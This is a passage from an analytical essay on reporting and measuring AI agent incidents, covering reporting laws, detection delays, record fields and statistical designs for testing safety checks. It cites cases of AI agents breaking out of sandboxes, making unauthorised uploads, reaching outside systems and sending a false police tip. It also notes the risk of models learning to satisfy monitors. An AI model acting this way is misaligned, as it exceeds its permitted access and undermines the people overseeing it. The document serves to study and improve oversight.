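Short deadlines do not guarantee timely data, because they usually start when a developer discovers an incident, rather than when it happens. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and 81 days passed before the police learned what had happened. The tip was not a critical safety incident, but if it had been, Anthropic could still have met California's 15-day deadline.

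TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, describes two similar delays. It says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. An incident report should therefore date the event, its discovery and its notification separately, because California's annual summaries could otherwise assign incidents to the wrong year.

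Requiring developers to report what they discover can also discourage them from looking, because a developer that never searches its transcripts will have little to report. OpenAI has proposed an amendment that partly addresses this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, but not agents that exchange messages on a website anyone can edit.

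### Mandatory or voluntary?

The main argument for mandatory reporting is how companies handled disclosure in 2026. CNA reports that they often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legal mandate and compares frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation. But the mandate would apply only after deployment, so it would miss incidents during testing, when most of this year's well-known breakouts happened.

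Voluntary reporting can cover events that no legislator thought to define. It also suits near misses, because a duty to report them is hard to enforce when outsiders may never learn that they occurred. Wei and Heim note that the Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Such schemes depend on trust, because a frank report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The National Law Review article advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations to keep the findings legally privileged. This may be good advice for the company, but it could keep the most useful part of the record from anyone trying to learn from it.

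Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability. A company might reasonably wonder whether a candid report to NIST would reach prosecutors, even though NIST is not a regulator. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a new Justice Department group that will organise AI enforcement and serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

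One way to encourage reporting is a safe harbour, which protects companies from legal liability for what they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends this, and suggests that developers could also pay a deposit that is refunded in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit's advantage is that it rewards reporting rather than a low number of incidents.

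The administration seems to be moving in this direction, but accounts differ on who would benefit. CNA reports that the November meeting discussed protection for critical infrastructure providers. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a recommendation that agencies limit liability for 12 months for cybersecurity incidents, so that AI companies report serious ones.

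Temporary protection for developers who report incidents could encourage reporting but distort comparisons over time. Suppose developers have 40 incidents a year and report 10 of them without protection and 20 with it. A safety measure introduced as the protection expired would appear to have halved the incident rate, because reports would fall from 20 back to 10.

### Detailed forms and mild labels

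More detailed forms can make incidents easier to classify, but they take longer to fill in. CISA introduced a more detailed form for cyber incidents in November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, it covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and describes the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard framework for attackers' behaviour. CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure. For an AI breakout, such a form would probably record how the agent got in, but not whether its instructions were clear or why the sandbox was connected.

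A broader federal rule would require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it was still awaiting White House approval in November. Many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope and less work. Their objection is reasonable, since filling in dozens of fields distracts engineers who are still containing an incident, and early answers about causes are often wrong. The EU code spreads the work out by having companies send a brief first report, update it at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

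The company usually decides which label applies, and it has an incentive to choose one that requires no report. California's fourth category depends on whether a model was deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe rose "materially". Suppose a laboratory finds 12 borderline cases a year. If its reviewers put six of them in this category one year and three the next, reports of such cases will fall by half even though the models haven't changed. But a company that fears a fine for failing to report, and not for reporting too much, may submit every doubtful case.

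Even outsiders who work from mostly public material get very different totals. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, while its author's tally of company reports and documented cases comes to more than 80. Counting each visa application separately would add 20. A regulator can limit this problem by requiring companies to submit the facts behind each label, and by having its own staff classify a random sample of cases, including those that companies decided were not reportable.

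### What GovAI would change

GovAI makes seven recommendations. Regulators should extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. They should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The brief proposes trials of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Developers should plan how to fix each failure, regulators should check that they do so, and the lessons should reach the whole industry.

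These changes would have brought the Hugging Face breach within California's law, and several would also help with evaluation. Better tracing could establish how many agents took part in an incident. Follow-up would establish when a developer introduced its fix, which evaluators need to know to tell which incidents came before it. Independent investigators are less likely than the company to choose a convenient label. The recommendations do not include reporting exposure, but regulators could mostly make up for this by adding run counts to the data that developers must preserve.

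Changing the law would disrupt the figures. If California began requiring reports of near misses in 2028, its total would jump even if safety had not changed. Officials could keep the figures comparable by marking every report that would have qualified under the old definition. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that combines incident reporting and independent audits with a partial override of state law. If Congress passed it and California stopped collecting its own reports, the state's series could end after a year or two, before it contained enough incidents to compare.

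## What would a laboratory have to record to measure the effect?

To measure the effect of a safety measure, a laboratory needs two linked tables. One has a row for every run, including the uneventful ones, and the other has a row for every incident and near miss. Most published proposals cover only the incident table. A laboratory can count its own runs without waiting for a law.

### The record, field by field

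| Field | What the laboratory enters | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and exposure | For every run: type of task, number of attempts, hours, number of agents | More activity looks like more danger |
| Model version | The exact model, standing instructions and tools | A new model's behaviour looks like an effect of the measure |
| Safeguards active | On, off or unknown for each safeguard during that run | Unprotected runs count against a safeguard |
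| Detection | Dates of the event and its discovery, and every method that found it | The recorded share changes |
| Model behaviour | What the model tried, what blocked it, whether it tried to stop | Prevention and containment look alike |
| Active failure | What a person did or left out just before | Dilution |
| Latent conditions | Yes, no or unknown for each, also for a sample of uneventful runs | A common condition looks like a cause |
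| Severity | Actual harm, recorded apart from its cause | A measure that only limits damage looks useless |
| Coder's confidence | One rating for what happened, another for why, plus each coder's original labels | Misclassification |

The number of runs is a poor measure of exposure if the runs differ in length. Suppose an agent breaks out on 1% of its attempts and nothing else ends the run. About 10% of runs with 10 attempts would include a breakout, compared with 63% of runs with 100 attempts, so a laboratory that lengthened its runs would see far more incidents per run from the same model. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, therefore measures exposure by the number of attempts an agent may make. The unit of exposure must also stay the same, but Bouke found 17 different units in 102 published evaluations, from a single tool call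 to a minute of running time.

If a laboratory introduces a new model and a new check on the same day, recording the version will not separate their effects. The laboratory would have to run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks.

The safeguards field should record which safeguards were active during the run, not which ones company policy calls for. Anthropic's models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards when they broke into real systems, so those incidents can't be used to measure how well the safeguards work.

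Staff should record every method that detected an incident, not just the first. Suppose a new monitor flags an event on Monday and an engineer would have reported it on Wednesday. If the record names only the monitor, an analyst who excludes the monitor's finds to make the count comparable with those from before it was introduced will also exclude an incident that the old methods would have caught.

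An analyst can use the two dates to correct for slow discovery. In one case in Bouke's audit, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian statistics portal on 18 June, and OpenAI detected it on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. A simple correction is to count only incidents found within, say, 90 days of happening, in both periods. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) instead uses past delays to estimate how many recent incidents have yet to surface. This estimate works only while the delays stay similar, and a new monitor will probably shorten them.

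A laboratory that gives its agents a way to abandon a task will need to record whether a model tried to stop. Only one of the 22 incident reports Bouke audited records whether the agent had this option, and it does so because the command for abandoning the task failed.

The sample of uneventful runs shows how common latent conditions are when nothing goes wrong, which incident records alone cannot show. If coders find time pressure in 80% of incidents and in 40% of 200 randomly chosen uneventful runs, the odds of time pressure are six times as high in the incidents. This does not prove that time pressure caused the incidents, since difficult tests may be both rushed and dangerous.

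The two confidence ratings are separate because people often know what a model did without knowing why. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, rated both for 18 incidents. In most cases they were highly confident about who had acted, but they were highly confident about the cause in only one, an academic experiment on price-fixing. Bouke's second coder, working without seeing the original answers, agreed with them fairly well on whether several agents had coordinated (kappa 0.74) and poorly on whether the task had been feasible within its limits (0.33). In nearly all the disagreements about feasibility, one coder gave a definite answer and the other answered "unknown". An analyst who has the ratings can calculate the effect with and without the doubtful cases.

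### What the existing proposals leave out

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to explain individual incidents, sorting causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, a log of changes to each model version, and the state of an agent's tools before, during and after an incident. These records are excellent for classifying model behaviour and reconstructing what happened.

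Their four types of cognitive error could also help to define a target category. Suppose an agent is adding a payment system to a website. Overlooking code that already does part of the job is an observation error, and not realising that subscribers need regular billing is an understanding error. Building its own card form when a safer one exists is a decision error, and leaving out error handling is an execution error. A tool that shows agents more of the existing code should mainly reduce observation errors. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe flaws in what an agent does and do not assume a human-like mind.

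But the framework has no field for exposure or for how the incident was found, and it does not require logs of a sample of uneventful runs. It also depends on logs that may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If a similar limit had applied to OpenAI's internal tests, nobody could have studied the unauthorised upload that OpenAI discovered after seven months.

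The template by Sidhu and colleagues is closer to a form that staff could fill in. It has an identifier that links the initial, follow-up and final reports, and dates for the incident's start, detection and end, each marked "known", "estimated" or "unknown". It also has fields for the model version, the actual use and the harm. Its list of suspected causes includes organisational context and governance gaps, which Ezell and colleagues' framework lacks.

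Its main gaps for measuring effects are exposure, the method of detection and agreement between coders. Reporters enter safeguards and known limitations in the same free-text box, so one might write "sandboxed" and another "no internet access" for the same set-up. An analyst would have to interpret each answer before counting anything.

Sidhu and colleagues also propose monitoring guidelines, which fill some of these gaps. Under the guidelines, organisations should keep time-stamped records of changes to safeguards and models, and log how many alerts were false and how many incidents their monitors missed. A monitor cannot count the incidents it missed, so organisations need another source for that number. The guidelines also set a target for the average time to detection. This average can mislead because it includes only detected incidents, so a monitor that stopped finding the hardest cases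 would appear to have become faster.

Of the three, only Bouke's proposed record includes exposure, with a row for each attempt. It also separates blocked attempts from successful ones, but it has no fields for human error or organisational weaknesses. None of the 102 evaluations in the audit published everything the record requires. Among the incidents they studied, Lemieux and Abouzeid found only one source with a usable denominator, the AI Security Institute's report of unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

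### Introducing a measure in stages

Even with good records, a laboratory needs a good comparison to measure the effect. One way to get one is a stepped wedge trial, in which groups start using a measure one after another, in random order, until all have it. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) recommends this particularly when people expect a measure to do more good than harm, or cannot introduce it everywhere at once. Both are likely to be true of a check on test environments.

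Suppose a laboratory divides its teams into two groups. The check halves the incident rate, but a new model in the second quarter doubles it. The table gives incidents per 1,000 runs.

| Quarter | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, no check | 10, no check |
| 2 | 10, with check | 20, no check |
| 3 | 10, with check | 10, with check |

Group A's rate never changes, so a before-and-after comparison would make the check look useless. Comparing the groups within the second quarter gives the correct ratio, 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls this a "vertical" comparison and warns that any analysis has to allow for changes over time.

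Analysts should compare teams by when they were due to start the check, even if some skipped it. Teams that skip it are probably the busiest, and they may have more incidents anyway. If engineers move between groups or share environments, the check can also benefit a group that has not officially started it, which makes the check's effect look smaller.

A laboratory may have too few teams for a staged trial. Four teams that start one at a time can do so in only 24 orders, so a test based purely on the random order cannot give a p-value below 1 in 24, or about 4%. *Five questions* argues that delaying a measure merely to study it is ethically unjustified if its benefit is not in real doubt, but that a staged trial is reasonable if the measure has to be introduced in phases anyway.

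### Comparing with a category that should not change

If every team has to start on the same day, the laboratory can use an interrupted time series. The analyst fits a trend to many months of data from before the change, extends it, and measures how far the later months depart from it. Suppose a laboratory introduces a check that does nothing while target incidents are falling by one a month, from 20 to 15 over the six months before the check and from 14 to 9 over the six months after. The monthly average falls from 17.5 to 11.5, a ratio of 0.66, but the later counts match the extended trend, so the analyst would find no effect.

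Other changes in the same month could also affect the number of incidents. To account for them, the analyst needs a control category, which the check cannot affect but which responds to the same changes in models, workload and monitoring. Suppose target incidents fall from 40 to 20 while wrongly deleted files, the control category, fall from 60 to 45. Target incidents are then at 0.5 of their earlier level and control incidents at 0.75. The estimated effect of the check is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 0.67, which means about a third fewer target incidents than expected without it.

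The correction widens the 95% confidence interval, which is 0.29 to 0.86 without it and 0.34 to 1.29 with it. The wider interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Incidents with stolen login details would be a bad control, because if the check shifted errors into that category, the control count would rise and the check would look more effective than it is.

### Planting incidents

A laboratory can estimate its recorded share by planting incidents. A small team inserts realistic incident transcripts into the logs, or stages harmless incidents in a closed environment, without telling the reviewers which ones are planted. The fraction that the reviewers find is the estimate. The team then removes the planted cases from the totals.

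Suppose the laboratory that recorded 30 incidents in the quarter before its check and 30 in the quarter after had also planted 40 incidents in each quarter, and reviewers found 12 in the first and 24 in the second. The recorded share rose from 30% to 60%, so with equal exposure the estimated true rate halved. The confidence interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is wide, from 0.24 to 1.05, partly because 40 planted incidents give an imprecise estimate of the share. With 200 planted in each quarter and the same percentages found, the interval would be 0.29 to 0.88.

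Planted incidents are useful only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. Copies of last year's break-ins will mostly test whether the monitor recognises those particular break-ins. Some laboratories may not test detection at all. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory that had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour or find effective remedies.

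### Searching twice

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed incidents without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals: they mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose two independent searches of the same logs find 60 and 50 incidents, with 30 in common. The second search found 30 of the 60 that the first had found, or half. If it also found half of all the incidents, its 50 are half the total:

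estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the two searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different incidents, so they missed about 20 of the estimated 100. Allowing only for chance, the range for the total is roughly 84 to 115.

This range assumes that finding an incident in one search does not change its chance of turning up in the other. If both searches tend to find the same easy cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there were 160 incidents, of which 60 left no trace in any log that either search covered. The searches could still find 60 and 50 incidents, with 30 in common, and the formula would still give 100.

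The opposite happens if the people doing the second search avoid transcripts that the first search flagged. If the overlap drops to 15, the estimate rises to 200. Poor matching has the same effect. If staff fail to notice that six incidents appear in both lists, the recorded overlap drops to 24 and the estimate rises to 125.

Searches that work differently, such as staff reports and a scan of network traffic, are less likely to miss the same incidents than two language models reading the same transcripts. A third search also helps, because analysts can then model some of the dependence between the searches' lists of incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) records which of several reporting systems listed each incident and estimates how many incidents none of them listed. All the systems were active throughout the study.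 If a laboratory switched on a monitor in March, it could not count February's incidents as ones the monitor had missed.

### One check from start to finish

To find out whether checking its test environments works, a laboratory could define the target category before looking at any results, as runs in which the model sent at least one request out of a supposedly sealed environment through an open connection. It would use wrongly deleted files as the control category and look for displacement in incidents involving stolen login details.

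Next, the laboratory estimates how many incidents it should expect to record. It runs 20,000 such tests a quarter. A small audit suggests that 2% of the environments (400) have an open connection and that models use it in 5% of those (20). Planted incidents suggest that reviewers find about 60% of incidents, so the laboratory should record about 12 a quarter.

The laboratory needs 49 incidents from before the check begins to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the incident rate. Collecting that many takes just over four quarters, but the laboratory has kept its old transcripts, so it can search last year's with this year's monitor instead of waiting. It still has to collect about a year of data after the check begins. It agrees in advance to require its outside partners to use the check if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the incident rate after the check to the rate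 before lies entirely below 1, and otherwise to look for a better check.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 80,000 | 88,000 |
| Target incidents recorded | 50 | 24 |
| Planted incidents found | 58 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Wrongly deleted files | 70 | 77 |
| Incidents with stolen login details | 15 | 18 |

The target count fell to 0.48 of its old level. Dividing this by the growth in runs (a factor of 1.10) and in the recorded share (1.05) gives a rate ratio of 0.41. Backups reveal nearly every wrongly deleted file, so the deletion count needs no correction for detection. Deletions per run did not change, which suggests that models and staff had not simply become more careful. Allowing for chance in all these numbers, the interval for the rate ratio is about 0.22 to 0.78, and the laboratory extends the check.

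The result for displacement is less clear. Incidents involving stolen login details rose by 9% per run, but there were so few that the true change could be anything from a fall of almost half to a doubling. The laboratory should keep watching that category.

The plan would fail if the laboratory counted only serious break-ins. At one a quarter, it would need 12 years of data from before the check. It could instead count open connections by probing environments from the inside just before the tests start. If 2% are open, the laboratory should find the 49 it needs in 2,450 probes, which would take less than two weeks. But if one faulty template typically opens ten environments at once, those ten count as one fault, and the laboratory would need ten times as many probes, which would take a little over a quarter.

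Staff should record any open connection they find, then close it. If even open connections are too rare to count, it is sensible to keep the check as long as it takes little work, because a sealed environment plainly blocks this route. A manual review that takes a lot of staff time and has no measurable effect would be harder to justify, and tests that replay old incidents could help a laboratory decide whether to keep it.

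### When near misses can stand in for accidents

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should treat near misses as data about the health of the whole system around a model. Whether near misses can replace accidents in a before-and-after comparison depends on how the safety measure works.

Bouke divides the risk of a breakout into how often an agent attempts something outside its limits (a) and what fraction of those attempts succeed (b). The rate of accidents is a × b, and the rate of near misses (blocked attempts) is a × (1 − b).

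| | Attempts | Share that succeed | Accidents | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| Training halves the attempts | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| Better isolation blocks more attempts | 200 | 1% | 2 | 198 |

Near misses are a valid stand-in for accidents when measuring the effect of the training, which halves both. With isolation, accidents fall by 80% but near misses rise by 4%, so anyone who counted only near misses would conclude that isolation had made things slightly worse. A check on connections has the same effect as isolation, so the laboratory should count open connections rather than blocked attempts.

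The share of attempts that succeed must also not change for other reasons. That share varied between evaluations in Bouke's audit. In one, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so they succeeded in half of the runs where they tried. In another, they made attempts in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. If a newer model succeeds more often when it tries, attempts can fall by half while accidents stay level. A laboratory that relies on near misses should therefore keep counting accidents too, and periodically check that the ratio between the two has not changed.

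Finally, the near misses need to be early steps towards the accident in question. BP learned little about explosions from its low injury rate, and a laboratory would learn equally little about break-ins from a model's harmless typing errors.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Recording all this takes less work than the number of fields suggests. Software can fill in the run table. If two coders each spend 90 minutes on each of 30 incidents a quarter, and someone spends 10 minutes on each of 200 uneventful runs, the total is about 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. Storage may be a bigger problem. When Anthropic widened its search, it searched its ordinary transcripts again with a better monitor. A laboratory that has deleted its transcripts cannot do this. Keeping every evaluation transcript for a few years seems worth the money, but customers' conversations need shorter limits to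 protect privacy.

Transcripts may contain personal data or instructions for an attack, which is a good reason to keep them confidential. The case for withholding the rate ratio, the definition of the target category and the share of planted incidents found is weaker. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping the full ones for investigators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites aviation's confidential reporting system as a way to encourage reporting.

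Gaming is harder to prevent. If managers reward a low incident rate, a team can lower the rate by adding thousands of trivial runs to the denominator or by moving doubtful cases into another category. Fixing the definitions in advance helps, as do the tamper-evident logs that Sidhu and colleagues recommend. People outside the team should plant the test incidents and recode a random sample of the real ones. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend keeping monitoring out of the reward calculation so that models do not learn to satisfy the monitor.

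Catastrophes are the hardest incidents to measure, because even a large laboratory should never have enough of them to count. If no catastrophe occurs in n independent runs, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would take about 30 million runs without a catastrophe, all in situations like those in which one might happen.

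The usual proposal is to measure the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires a sandbox, a monitor and a human responder all to fail, and each fails once in 100 tests. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if the monitor misses half the attempts that get through the sandbox, and the responder ignores half of those, all three fail once in 400 attempts. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this difference, but near misses could if the laboratory records which barriers had already failed when something stopped the model.
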